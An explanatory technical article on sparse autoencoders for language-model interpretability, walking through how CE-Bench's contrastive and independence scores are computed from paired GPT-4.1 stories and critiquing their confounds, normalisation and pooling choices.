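# Contrastive and Independence Scores for Sparse Autoencoders: How They Are Computed and Where They Mislead

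## Sparse autoencoders and the problem of judging them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model. It rewrites that activity as a mixture of many units, called latents, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each latent stands for something a person can name. Contrastive and independence scores are meant to measure how far a given SAE achieves this. *CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025) proposes both scores and computes them from the latents' responses to pairs of short stories, without using a second language model as a judge.

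### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In the simplest case, each number is the output of one neuron. An obvious way to try to interpret the model is to find out what makes each neuron respond.

Interpreting a language model by looking at individual neurons works badly. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and most neurons in language models are like this. An observer who knows that such a neuron is active on a token learns very little about the token.

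The usual explanation comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Here, a feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is in French". A model has use for far more features than it has neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses the pigeonhole principle to show that features cannot have one neuron each if they outnumber the neurons. The model instead stores each feature as a direction, which is a particular pattern across many neurons. There are too many directions for the space, so some overlap, and anyone who reads off one feature also picks up a little of the features that overlap with it. This works because features are sparse. Most are absent from most tokens, so two overlapping features seldom occur together and interfere.

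A neuron can be polysemantic with or without superposition, and either way it is the wrong unit to interpret. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that even orthogonal feature directions produce polysemantic neurons if they do not line up with the neuron axes. Bricken and colleagues give a toy example without superposition, in which a model has one on/off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features that each predict a different next token. If the neuron fires for only the first feature, three tokens remain equally likely whenever it is off, and the average loss is ¾ × ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for the first two features, two tokens are equally likely whether it is on or off, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Minimizing loss therefore produces the polysemantic neuron.

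### How a sparse autoencoder works

Bricken and colleagues, and independently Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, looked for better units with an SAE. It has two halves. The encoder turns the activations for one token into a longer list of latent values, and the decoder tries to rebuild the original activations from that list. In the standard form, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, write out:

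h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

Here x is the list of activations, h is the list of latent values and x̂ is the reconstruction. The W's and b's are weights and offsets that the SAE learns. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so a latent can be off. Each column of W_D is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction when it is on.

The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which adds up the absolute values of all the latents (the L1 norm) and multiplies the sum by λ. Without this penalty, the SAE could spread each token over thousands of latents, which would then be no easier to interpret than neurons.

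A toy case with two activations and three latents shows how both terms of the loss affect training. Let x = (3, 4), let the encoder's three rows be (1, −1), (−2, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and set the offsets to zero. The encoder computes −1, −2 and 5, and ReLU turns these into h = (0, 0, 5). If the decoder's directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the reconstruction is exact, since 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). At λ = 0.2 the loss is 0 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.0. The first two latents could also reconstruct x exactly, with values 3 and 4, but the loss would be 0.2 × 7 = 1.4, so training favours the solution with one active latent. The L1 penalty also encourages the SAE to understate its latents' values. If the third latent's value drops from 5 to 4.9, the squared error rises to only 0.01 while the penalty falls to 0.98, which lowers the total loss to 0.99. Several later designs aim to prevent this.

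The width of an SAE is its number of latents. Karvonen and colleagues train SAEs with roughly 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. The layer they use has 2,304 activations per token, so the widest SAE has about 28 latents per activation. L0 is the average number of latents active on one token. It is 1 in the toy case, but researchers mostly work with values between 20 and 200. An SAE with a low L0 is called sparse, and one with a high L0 is called dense.

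Reconstruction fidelity is how closely x̂ matches x, and it has two common measures. The first is explained variance, which *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) defines as one minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the total variance of the activations, so that 1 is perfect. The second is loss recovered, which measures how well the language model predicts the next token when x̂ replaces x, on a scale where 0 is as bad as setting the activations to zero and 1 is as good as using x itself. If the model's prediction loss is 2.0 normally, 10.0 with the activations at zero and 2.4 with the reconstruction, loss recovered is 0.95.

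Dead latents are those that never fire on any text in the evaluation set. They count towards the width but do nothing. Shi and colleagues cite work by Gao and others in which up to 90 per cent of the latents in very wide SAEs died without preventive measures. With such measures, 7 per cent died in an SAE of 16 million latents.

Seven types of SAE come up again and again in benchmark results:

- The standard SAE is the design above, with ReLU and an L1 penalty.
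- A top-k SAE has no penalty. It keeps the k largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero, so whoever trains it picks L0 directly.
- A batch-top-k SAE makes the same selection across a whole batch of tokens, and a complicated token can then use more latents than a simple one.
- JumpReLU gives every latent its own learned threshold, below which the latent stays at zero.
- A gated SAE separates the decision whether a latent fires from the calculation of how strongly, and applies the penalty only to the first, which removes most of the understatement.
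- P-anneal leaves the encoder as it is and changes the sparsity penalty in the course of training.
- A Matryoshka SAE has to rebuild the activations several times over, first from a small group of latents, then from larger groups that contain it. General concepts tend to settle in the small group.

### No answer key

The many SAE designs are hard to compare because nobody has a list of the features that a language model really uses. Researchers therefore can't check an SAE's latents against known answers, as they can check an image classifier against labelled photographs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) treats every current measure as a proxy for this reason. Bricken and colleagues had already spent some time looking for a single number that could serve as test loss does elsewhere in machine learning, but reported finding nothing satisfactory.

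Reconstruction and sparsity, the two terms of the training loss, are the most tempting proxies for an SAE's quality because they are available for every SAE. For some years, researchers justified most new designs by showing better reconstruction at the same L0. Karvonen and colleagues argue against relying on this, since an SAE of infinite width with an L0 of 1 could in principle hold a separate latent for every activation pattern that ever occurs, reconstruct each one perfectly, and explain nothing. Shi and colleagues report that, at many sites, gated SAEs matched the fidelity of standard SAEs with about half the L0, but blinded human raters found the latents of both kinds about equally interpretable.

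One way to address this problem is to build artificial data in which the features are known. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generate activations from 16,384 synthetic features and check which of them an SAE recovers. They present this as a lower bound, because an SAE that fails on data built to suit it is unlikely to work on a real language model. Passing the test proves much less, since real features may not have the same structure.

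The other way is to collect many imperfect measures and compare their results, as SAEBench does with its eight metrics. Karvonen and colleagues published the suite with more than 200 SAEs of the seven types above, trained on Gemma-2-2B and the smaller Pythia-160M.

| Metric | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered (read against L0) | Whether the language model still predicts text well with the SAE's reconstruction in place of its activations |
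| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can tell, from a description of a latent, which texts activate it |
| Sparse probing | Whether one latent, or a few, are enough to detect a labelled concept such as sentiment |
| Feature absorption | How often a general latent stays silent where a more specific latent has taken over its role |
| RAVEL | Whether an edit to the latents can move Paris to Japan and leave its language French |
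| Unlearning | Whether suppressing some latents removes dangerous biology knowledge and spares other subjects |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether switching off a few latents rids a classifier of an unwanted cue, such as gender in a test of profession |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether switching off the latents for one class harms the detector for that class alone |

Chanin notes one later addition, a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets where the original had five.

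The metrics rank SAEs differently. Matryoshka SAEs are slightly behind on reconstruction but best on five of the eight metrics. A low L0 tends to help automated interpretability and hurt reconstruction. A good score can also reflect a defect in the SAE. In the first release, in December 2024, standard SAEs appeared to have relatively little feature absorption. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) then improved their training method and reported, in the March update to the *SAEBench* web page, that these SAEs had the most absorption of any type. They attributed the earlier result to a large share of dead latents. They decline to merge the eight metrics into a single score because any choice of weights would be arbitrary.

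### Asking a language model

Of the eight, the automated interpretability score comes closest to measuring whether a person could make sense of an SAE's latents, which is what most people want to know about an SAE. Gulko and colleagues also check CE-Bench against this score, so how it works matters for everything that follows.

SAEBench starts with a random sample of 1,000 latents that are not dead. The evaluators run 2 million tokens of text through the language model and the SAE, in stretches of 128 tokens, and record where each latent fires. For each latent, they select the stretches on which it fired most strongly, plus others drawn at random, with stronger activations more likely to be chosen. They mark the tokens that activated the latent and ask a judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, to describe what the latent responds to, which might be "names of rivers".

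To test the description, the evaluators assemble fourteen new passages: two that activate the latent most strongly, two sampled in proportion to its activation, and ten chosen at random. They shuffle the passages, remove the marks, and give them to a judge along with the description. The judge predicts which passages activate the latent. Its accuracy is the latent's score, and the SAE's score is the average over the sampled latents.

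A rare latent will usually be silent on all ten random stretches. A judge that answered "none" every time would then be right on ten out of fourteen, or 71 per cent, so the useful part of the scale runs only from 71 to 100 per cent.

In an older version of the method, which Gulko and colleagues describe in their related work section, the judge has to simulate the latent's activation on every token from the description alone. The score is the similarity between the simulated and real values. This is a harder task than the one in SAEBench, where the judge only answers yes or no for each stretch of text.

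Gulko and colleagues want to avoid using either version of the judge. They argue that its answers vary from run to run, that it may introduce its own biases, and that other researchers cannot reliably reproduce the result. They say repeating the prompts only partly helps. They also object to the expense and describe their own method as much cheaper.

These reasons are not equally strong. Karvonen and colleagues report that automated interpretability takes about nine minutes on a 16,000-latent SAE, compared with 45 for RAVEL, so the time will mainly matter to someone who scores hundreds of SAEs or wants a score at every stage of training. The variation between runs seems small, at least on the SAE that Chanin scored five times (mean 0.839, standard deviation 0.004). Reproducibility over years is a stronger objection, because the judge is a commercial model that its owner can change or withdraw.

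Bias is the hardest problem to address. A judge that describes a certain kind of latent poorly will do so on every run, so averaging will not help. Karvonen and colleagues point to earlier work in which such judges' verdicts correlated with people's. Even so, they used a statistical method to choose which latents to switch off for their spurious correlation test, citing the cost and possible biases of a language-model judge.

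CE-Bench instead compares activations on carefully chosen texts. Gulko and colleagues run the language model and the SAE on two opposed stories about one subject. They measure how much the latents change between the stories and how far the latents' response to that subject differs from the average over all subjects.

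## Writing the pairs of contrasting texts

### From WikiData to 5,000 pairs

The subjects of the stories come from WikiData, a public database of facts that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia. Gulko and colleagues collected over 117 million entries and used rules to discard those that were too obscure, abstract or ambiguous for an average English speaker, which left about 16,000. They drew 1,000 of these at random, reviewed them by hand, and had OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 write five pairs of stories about each, for a total of 5,000 pairs.

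GPT-4.1 wrote each pair in response to four prompts:

1. Describe the subject in its "high, extreme form". One of the examples in the prompt turns "angry" into "extremely mad, furious, and enraged".
2. Describe the exact opposite of the subject without using the subject's name. Here "angry" becomes "very calm, peaceful, and relaxed".
3. Write a short story about the first description.
4. Rewrite that story to fit the second description.

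For the subject "computer", the first description presents an ultra-fast machine with enormous memory, and the second presents a powerless object that can't calculate or store anything. The first story is about the Apex Computer, which maps the world's weather, breaks codes and designs molecules all at once. The second is about the Null Device, which sits in a dusty corner and can't add two numbers.

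CE-Bench does not use a language model as a judge, but one still influences the results because it wrote all the texts. This is less of a problem than using a judge, because the stories are public and fixed, so everyone who runs the benchmark uses the same ones. However, any bias in the stories is also fixed. Gulko and colleagues acknowledge that the stories may favour models that capture GPT-4's style well, and that synthetic fiction covers only a narrow range of text.

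### What changes between the two stories

According to Gulko and colleagues, the two stories in a pair "differ only in a targeted semantic attribute". They expect latents for that attribute to change between the stories, and latents for the subject's core identity to stay the same. The method depends on there being only one difference, because if several things change at once, nobody can tell which of them a latent responded to.

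The stories in the "computer" pair differ in a lot besides computing power. The first is full of admiration and the second is bleak. The first uses the word "computer" twice, while the second never uses it because its prompt bans the subject's name. The second story has eight negating words ("not", "nor", "nothing" and five uses of "no") and the first has two. The last sentence of the first story also repeats the phrase "high, extreme form" from the prompt.

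The stories also differ in length, at 113 words and 91. CE-Bench averages each latent's activation over all the tokens of a story, so the difference in length has only a small effect. For example, suppose that every word is one token and that a latent fires exactly once in each story, with a value of 100. Its average is then 0.88 in the first story and 1.10 in the second, although it responded to both in the same way.

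An accidental difference in wording would matter little if it appeared in only one of the 5,000 pairs, but the same four prompts produced every pair, so many such differences probably recur. If the first story usually praises its subject and the second usually doesn't, a single latent for praise could show the largest difference on thousands of pairs. CE-Bench keeps only the largest difference on each pair, so that one latent could give the SAE a good score whatever the other latents do. Gulko and colleagues print only the "computer" pair in full, but anyone can download the dataset and count how often such differences recur.

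The subject's name causes a different problem. A latent for computers is part of the subject's core identity, so it should activate similarly in both stories. If the second story leaves out the word "computer", the latent may well stop activating, and it will then look like a latent for the contrasted attribute.

The highest-scoring latents that Gulko and colleagues give as examples hint that the subject itself may drop out of the second story. They took the descriptions of these latents from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue. For "atomic nucleus", the latent with the largest difference between the stories responds to labels from scientific terminology. For "digital signal", it responds to numerical data and measurements. Gulko and colleagues count these as successes because the descriptions fit the subjects. But any story about an atomic nucleus would contain scientific terminology, whether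 or not the nucleus is in an extreme form. By their own hypothesis, such a latent should have stayed much the same in both stories. A large difference would be expected if the second story was no longer about the subject, though two examples are too few to settle the matter.

### Subjects without an opposite

The examples in the prompts, "active" and "angry", are adjectives with obvious opposites. The subjects that Gulko and colleagues name are nouns, and only some of them have obvious opposites. The opposite of a majority is a minority, and the opposite of a digital signal could be an analogue one. The opposite of an elder brother might be a younger brother, an elder sister, an only child or a stranger, and each of these changes a different attribute. For an atomic nucleus, which is small and dense, the candidates include the electrons around it, empty space, and something large and loose.

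GPT-4.1 has to use one of these, and it may use different ones across the five pairs for a subject. In the "computer" pair, it used an object that does nothing. That works for almost any noun, so if GPT-4.1 did this often, much of the dataset contrasts something impressive with something useless, and the 1,000 subjects provide much less variety than their number suggests.

One remedy would be to name the attribute in the prompt, for example by asking for one story about a fast computer and one about a slow computer. Both stories could then use the word "computer", and a reader could check whether they differ in the computer's speed. But someone would have to choose a suitable attribute for every subject and drop the subjects that have none.

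### Other ways to build a contrast

Gulko and colleagues based part of their design on work by Chen and others (2025) on persona vectors. To get a vector for a trait such as "evil", Chen and others take the difference between a model's activations when it responds with that trait and its activations when it responds with an opposing one, such as "helpful". Averaging these differences over many responses largely cancels out what is peculiar to any one response, but keeps whatever always accompanies the trait, such as a hostile tone.

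Researchers have several other options, which trade control against variety:

| Contrast | What stays the same | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed stories (CE-Bench) | The broad topic and parts of the plot | Easy to produce in bulk, but tone, wording and length vary |
| Opposed personas | The model that writes the responses | Covers character traits, and style changes with the trait |
| Entity swaps (RAVEL, 2024) | The sentence around the entity | Needs recorded facts about every entity, such as a city's country |
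| Minimal pairs | Every word but one | Covers only distinctions that one word can carry |
| Labelled natural text | Nothing, unless researchers match the texts | Plenty of real language, but labels go along with vocabulary and style |

Latents chosen by comparing labelled texts may respond to particular words rather than to the labelled concept. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested a common method of finding latents that represent reasoning, which is to run an SAE on texts with and without step-by-step reasoning and keep the latents whose activations differ most. They kept the top 100 in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, then inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activate each latent into texts without reasoning. Between 45 and 90 per cent of the latents became active. Many of the supposed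 reasoning latents were responding to cues such as "wait" and "but", which are common in reasoning texts. For the latents that stayed inactive, a language model wrote texts without reasoning that activated them, and paraphrases of reasoning texts that did not.

Ma and colleagues also suggest why SAEs might be prone to this. A cue like "wait" looks much the same in every text, but the reasoning takes a different form each time. Suppose the cue contributes 1 to the activations along a single direction, and the rest of the text contributes the same total energy (the sum of squares), spread at random over 100 other directions. Each of those directions typically gets about 0.1. With one latent per direction and λ = 0.4, the L1 penalty subtracts 0.2 from every latent and sets any negative result to zero. The cue's latent falls to 0.8. Ma and colleagues prove a theorem by which at most 5.4 per cent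 of the energy in the other 100 directions survives. They call this model deliberately simple, since it assumes that the SAE already has all the right directions and leaves out how it learns them. But the same logic would apply to CE-Bench if praise takes a similar form in most of the first stories while the opposite of the subject takes a new form in each pair.

Minimal pairs remove most differences between the texts other than the one being studied. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (Hardy and Padó, 2026) used BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other breaks a rule by changing one word. For each type of rule, the paper looked for latents that were more active on average on the ungrammatical sentences. It then switched off the top latents (15 in GPT-2, a small older model) and compared the effect with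 switching off the same number of random latents.

If these latents detect broken rules, switching them off should raise the probability the model assigns to ungrammatical sentences, hardly change the probability it assigns to grammatical ones, and have a larger effect on the ungrammatical ones. The first happened in most cases, but all three happened together, with statistical significance, in just one of the 78 combinations of six models and 13 types of rule. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2, switching off the chosen latents raised the log-likelihood of ungrammatical sentences by 0.26 and that of grammatical sentences by 0.23, while switching off random latents lowered both by about 0.02. The chosen latents therefore affected the model's predictions, but almost as much for grammatical sentences as for ungrammatical ones. Hardy and Padó can't say whether the fault lies with their selection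 score, with the SAEs, or with a signal spread over several layers. Using texts that differed by one word did not ensure that the latents with the largest contrast were specific to that difference.

Minimal pairs can also test whether the latents for a subject's identity are stable. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) compared sentences of the form "This is a shovel" with "This is a yellow shovel", looking only at the latents on the noun. In 200 such sequences, with up to five adjectives each, typically 20 to 60 per cent of the latents that were active on the bare noun switched off, and more adjectives switched off more of them. Since a yellow shovel is still a shovel, one would expect the noun's latents to stay on and a few others to become active.

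This is evidence against the assumption that only the contrasted attribute will change. If one harmless adjective can disturb so many latents, a rewritten story should disturb many more. CE-Bench may be less affected than this comparison suggests, because Bolik and colleagues count a latent as lost however weakly it was active before, while CE-Bench measures the size of each change. Its averages over a whole story should also smooth out some of the fluctuation. But for top-k SAEs, some loss is unavoidable, since every latent that switches on for "yellow" displaces another.

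Many latents change between paired inputs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses SAEs with 16,000 latents on each of the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B. About 10,700 to 31,100 latents differ between the clean and corrupted versions of an input, or roughly 400 to 1,200 per layer. Some latent will always have the largest difference, so a baseline is needed to tell whether that difference is meaningful.

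### Checking a set of pairs

Traces of an edit can be enough to produce a near-perfect score, as a study from outside SAE research shows. *ChainCheck* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) examined tests in which a system has to tell whether a set of passages contains all the links needed to answer a question. Researchers often create the incomplete sets by editing complete ones, for example by changing a name in one passage so that it no longer connects to another. Han and colleagues tried a scorer that measured only how probable the text of each passage was, without following the links. It scored 0.997 on 2,214 pairs, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, because the edits made the text a little odd.

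They addressed this by adding a third version, in which the name changes in both passages. This version has traces of editing, but the links still hold, so a system that reacts to it is reacting to the edit.

The equivalent for CE-Bench would be to have GPT-4.1 rewrite the Apex Computer story as another story about a powerful computer, which gives two stories from the same side of the contrast. Any difference in activations between these two stories is due to rewriting alone, and the difference for the opposed pair should be clearly larger. The existing stories could also provide a baseline without any new text. Each subject has five first stories and five second stories, which give 20 same-side pairs per subject and 20,000 in all. These stories are not rewrites of one another, so their plots and invented names will vary more, and the baseline will probably be too high.

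The shuffled-partner comparison pairs the Apex Computer story with the second story for another subject, such as "elder brother". Which latent has the largest difference is more informative than the size of the difference, because the topic has changed too. If it is the same latent as with the correct partner, it does not depend on the opposition between the two original stories. A latent that ranks first for many subjects probably responds to tone or negation, while one that ranks first only for "computer" probably responds to the subject's name or vocabulary.

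Whoever generates the stories can match their length and wording by setting a word limit, using the subject's name in both stories or neither, and deleting phrases carried over from the prompt. A simple classifier can then test whether this worked. Han and colleagues trained one on surface properties such as length and word overlap. It scored 0.959 at telling complete sets from sets with all the supporting passages removed, but only 0.568 when the difference was a substituted name. For CE-Bench, one could give a classifier each story's length and its number of negations and words of praise, and train it to predict which story came first. In the "computer" pair, any one of these would be enough to identify the first story. Accuracy near 50 per cent would indicate that these cues don't distinguish the stories, though cues the classifier wasn't given still might.

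The classifier needs to be tested on subjects it did not see in training, so all five pairs on a subject have to stay on the same side of the split. Otherwise it can learn what stories about computers look like and apply that to other stories about computers. Such mistakes are easy to miss. In an early version of their data, Han and colleagues sorted related examples into 120 groups when there should have been 18,534, and their surface classifier scored 0.608 on the substituted names until they corrected the grouping. The same split is useful for latents. If someone decides from 800 subjects that a latent stands for computing power, the other 200 can show whether it also responds to powerful engines and generous kings. Holding out subjects won't expose a pattern that GPT-4.1 repeats in every story, however, because the held-out stories come from the same four prompts. Finding such a pattern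 requires a second set of pairs, with different prompts and preferably a different writer.

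## Computing the contrastive score and the independence score

Running the SAE on each story in a pair produces a table of numbers, with a row for every token and a column for every latent. Gulko and colleagues reduce the two tables to two scores by averaging, adding and subtracting. No step involves training or randomness, so the same SAE gets the same scores every time.

### The formulas

They start by averaging each latent over the tokens of a story. If a story has T tokens and h_t is the list of latent values on token t, the average is

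V = (h_1 + h_2 + … + h_T) / T

V1 is this average for the first story and V2 is the same average for the second, each with one entry per latent. On a story of five tokens, a latent with the values 0, 10, 0, 10 and 0 gets an entry of 4.0, and so does a latent with the value 4 on every token. The average therefore leaves out where in the story a latent fired, which a person would look at to work out what the latent responds to.

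The contrastive score C is the largest change in any latent's average between the two stories:

C = max |V1 − V2|

The formula subtracts latent by latent, the bars remove any minus signs, and "max" picks the largest result, a step called max pooling.

For the independence score I, Gulko and colleagues add the two averages, which gives each latent's total response to the subject. They then look for the latent whose total is furthest from its usual level:

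I1 = V1 + V2

I = max |I1 − Iavg|

Iavg is the mean of I1 over all 5,000 story pairs. Since every subject has five pairs, all subjects count equally towards Iavg, and each subject gets five separate values of I.

### An example with three latents

Suppose an SAE has three latents. Latent 1 responds mostly to computers, latent 2 mostly to rivers, and latent 3 to something that occurs in every story, such as commas. The dataset has three subjects with one story pair each.

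| Subject | V1 | V2 | Difference | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | (4.0, 0.5, 1.0) | (1.0, 0.5, 1.2) | (3.0, 0, 0.2) | 3.0 |
| River | (0.2, 3.0, 1.1) | (0.2, 2.5, 0.9) | (0, 0.5, 0.2) | 0.5 |
| Chair | (0.3, 0.2, 1.0) | (0.3, 0.4, 1.0) | (0, 0.2, 0) | 0.2 |

Adding V1 and V2 gives the totals. Their average over the three subjects, Iavg, is about (2.0, 2.4, 2.1).

| Subject | Total (I1) | Departure from Iavg | I |
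|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | (5.0, 1.0, 2.2) | (3.0, 1.4, 0.1) | 3.0 |
| River | (0.4, 5.5, 2.0) | (1.6, 3.1, 0.1) | 3.1 |
| Chair | (0.6, 0.6, 2.0) | (1.4, 1.8, 0.1) | 1.8 |

Latent 2 is a good river latent because it is high in both river stories and low in the other four. Its contrastive score C is only 0.5, though, because C measures change and this latent hardly changes. It scores better on independence. The two scores can also count the same thing twice. If a latent averages 4.0 in one story and almost never fires elsewhere in a large dataset, its difference and its departure are both about 4.0.

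### When silence counts

Chair has no latent of its own, but its independence score is 1.8, more than half of what the other two subjects get. The score comes from the river latent, whose total on the chair stories is 0.6, compared with an average of 2.4. Because the formula ignores the sign of the difference, an unusually low total counts as much as an unusually high one.

This is largely because there are only three subjects, so river alone raises the average a lot. If we added 997 subjects with the same values as chair, the score for chair would fall to about 0.005, while computer would rise to 4.4 and river to 4.9.

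Even with 1,000 subjects, a latent's inactivity on one subject can affect that subject's score if the latent is active on many others. Suppose a latent has a total of s on a fraction p of the subjects and zero on the rest. Its average is ps, so it departs from the average by (1 − p)s where it is active and by ps where it is inactive. A latent for praise with a total of 200 on 60 per cent of subjects would depart by 120 on every subject whose stories contain no praise. A dedicated chair latent with a total of 100 would depart by just under 100 on the chair stories. If those stories contained no praise, the praise latent would determine the score for chair.

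Gulko and colleagues give both scores for only one story pair, and those scores don't show which of these happened. On the "computer" pair, one latent of a JumpReLU SAE has the largest difference, 109.27, and another has the largest departure, 195.90. If the second latent rarely fires on other subjects, its two averages add up to at least 195.90. Since they differ by at most 109.27, the smaller one must be at least 43. The latent would then be active in both stories, as one would hope for a computer latent. But its average total across the dataset could also be above 195.90, with the latent much less active than usual on this pair. Reporting the sign of the departure would distinguish these cases.

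### Stable latents earn nothing

The contrastive score rises when attribute latents change between the stories, but it doesn't rise when identity latents stay the same, although Gulko and colleagues expect both. Suppose the river latent averaged 5.5 and 0 in the two river stories, instead of the example's 3.0 and 2.5. C for river would rise from 0.5 to 5.5, and the value of I would stay at 3.1 because the total is unchanged. An identity latent that switches off when GPT-4.1 rewrites the story therefore improves the SAE's score.

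The mismatch seems to have arisen during revision. In the first version of the paper, Gulko and colleagues hypothesised only that latents associated with a subject would respond differently to two opposed descriptions of it, and the formula fits that hypothesis well. The published version adds that identity latents should be stable, but the formula has no new term to measure stability.

Such a term would need a way to tell identity latents from attribute latents. One option is to use four of a subject's five pairs to find latents that respond to it much more than to other subjects, then check whether they stay on in the fifth pair. The ratio of the smaller average activation to the larger could measure this. In the example, it is 0.83 for the river latent and 0.25 for the computer latent, latent 1. The low ratio is a fault if latent 1 represents computers, because it should then have stayed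 on in the second story, but not if it represents computing power. The activations on these two stories are the same in either case, so someone would have to check other texts.

### The normalisation puzzle

The published version by Gulko and colleagues also applies min-max normalisation to the list of differences, and something similar to the list of departures, before max pooling. Min-max normalisation subtracts the smallest value in a set from every value and then divides by the range, so the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1.

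If the set is the list of differences for one story pair, this makes the score useless. The differences for computer, (3.0, 0, 0.2), become (1, 0, 0.07), those for river become (0, 1, 0.4), and those for chair become (0, 1, 0). The largest value is always 1, so every SAE would get C = 1 on every pair unless all its latents changed by the same amount. The same is true of I.

The published results can't have come from this calculation. It would give 1 for both scores of the "computer" pair, but the published scores are 109.27 and 195.90. Gulko and colleagues also compare their rankings of 48 SAEs with those from SAEBench's automated interpretability score. They measure pair agreement, the share of all pairs of SAEs that both benchmarks put in the same order, so guessing would give 50 per cent. Ranking by C alone gives 65.07 per cent, but if C were 1 for every SAE, they would all tie and couldn't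 be ranked.

The stated reason for normalising is also odd. Gulko and colleagues want every latent to contribute on a comparable scale, and they worry that a single latent with moderate values could otherwise make an SAE look perfect. But raw differences have no upper limit, so no raw score counts as perfect. Scaling within one story pair would give every SAE the top score because of a single latent, which is the problem they wanted to avoid.

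They may have meant a different set of values. The table applies five readings to the contrastive scores in the example.

| Where the smallest and largest values come from | C for computer, river, chair | How it fits the published results |
|---|---|---|
| All latents, on one story pair | 1, 1, 1 | Can't rank SAEs |
| One latent, over all story pairs | 1, 1, 0.4 | Can't produce 109.27 |
| All latents and all story pairs of one SAE | 1, 0.17, 0.07 | Can't produce 109.27 |
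| The finished scores of all the SAEs | 3.0, 0.5, 0.2 before scaling | Fits if 109.27 is a value before scaling |
| No normalisation | 3.0, 0.5, 0.2 | Fits |

The second reading best fits the stated aim of putting latents on a comparable scale, but it would work badly. The comma latent changes by 0.2 on computer and on river and by 0 on chair. Scaling turns these changes into 1, 1 and 0, so a trivial fluctuation counts as much as the computer latent's change of 3.0. In an SAE with 65,000 latents, nearly every latent would reach 1 on at least one of the 5,000 story pairs. That averages about 13 latents per pair, so almost every pair would score 1.

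The first version of the paper points towards the last reading. Gulko and colleagues describe no normalisation there, but they give the same 109.27 and 195.90 for the "computer" pair. They also report the same pair agreement, 70.12 per cent, for the average of C and I as the published version reports for the sum, and the sum and the average rank SAEs the same way. Normalising the finished scores would change how much C and I each contribute to the sum, and so would probably have changed some rankings. Most likely, either the published numbers contain no normalisation, or the first version already normalised the finished scores without mentioning it.

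Anyone who wants to reproduce the scores should take this step from the released code and state which version they used, because the choice affects what a score means. Without normalisation, C and I are in the units of the SAE's latents, and the forum post *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders* reports that the size of latent values correlates with the size of the model's activations. The values can be very large. The first "computer" story has 113 words, so if every word is one token, a latent that fired on only one token would need a value of over 12,000 to produce an average of 109.

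### From 5,000 story pairs to one score

The formulas give a C and an I for every story pair, but a benchmark needs one of each for the whole SAE. Gulko and colleagues don't specify how they get the overall scores from the per-pair scores. They describe max pooling as producing a score "for the entire SAE" and call 109.27 the SAE's final contrastive score, even though it comes from a single pair.

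Averaging is the obvious way to combine the pair scores, but choosing another method can change which SAE ranks higher. In the example, the average of C over the three subjects is 1.23, the median is 0.5 and the maximum is 3.0. A second SAE with a C of 1.5 on all three subjects would beat the first on the average and the median but lose on the maximum.

The order of the steps matters too. One could average each latent's differences over all the story pairs before taking the largest. The example would then give 1.0, since the computer latent changes by 3.0 on one subject and doesn't change on the other two. Now suppose there are 1,000 subjects, each with its own latent that changes by 3.0 on that subject and stays constant on all others. Taking the maximum first gives a score of 3.0, while averaging first gives 0.003. For an SAE in which one latent for praise changes by 3.0 on every pair,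 both orders give 3.0. Averaging first would therefore strongly favour an SAE that picks up one recurring difference in GPT-4.1's style over an SAE with a separate latent for every subject, whereas taking the maximum first gives them the same score.

### Choosing the largest latent

Max pooling keeps only one latent for each story pair. Gulko and colleagues justify this by pointing to the "computer" pair, where a few latents have high scores and most are close to zero. They conclude that interpretability is concentrated in a few latents, and that averaging would obscure their scores.

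Part of the argument is sound, because averaging over all latents can hide a large change in a few. If 20 of 16,000 latents change by 10, they add only 0.0125 to the average change, and small fluctuations in thousands of other latents could easily outweigh that. But the pattern on the "computer" pair is poor evidence that interpretability is concentrated in a few latents. Training forces an SAE to keep most latents at zero on any one token, so most will have little or no activity on a story of about a hundred words, even if none of them are interpretable.

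Max pooling also penalizes SAEs that describe a subject in more detail. One SAE might have separate latents for fast calculation, large memory and reliability, while another has a single latent for computing power. If each of the three latents changes by 1.0 and the single latent changes by 3.0, the more detailed SAE gets a third of the other's score.

Gulko and colleagues tested two alternatives. Mean pooling averages over all latents. The outlier count is the number of latents more than one standard deviation from that average. It doesn't measure how large the differences are, and it includes latents that are unusually low. In the example, the differences for river are 0, 0.5 and 0.2, with an average of 0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.21. Both 0 and 0.5 are therefore outliers, and river gets a count of 2. Computer gets only 1, despite a much larger change.

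The published comparison combines the pooled values in a fixed formula that adds the two scores and subtracts a quarter of a sparsity term. In the first version, Gulko and colleagues fitted the weights by linear regression to match SAEBench's scores as closely as possible.

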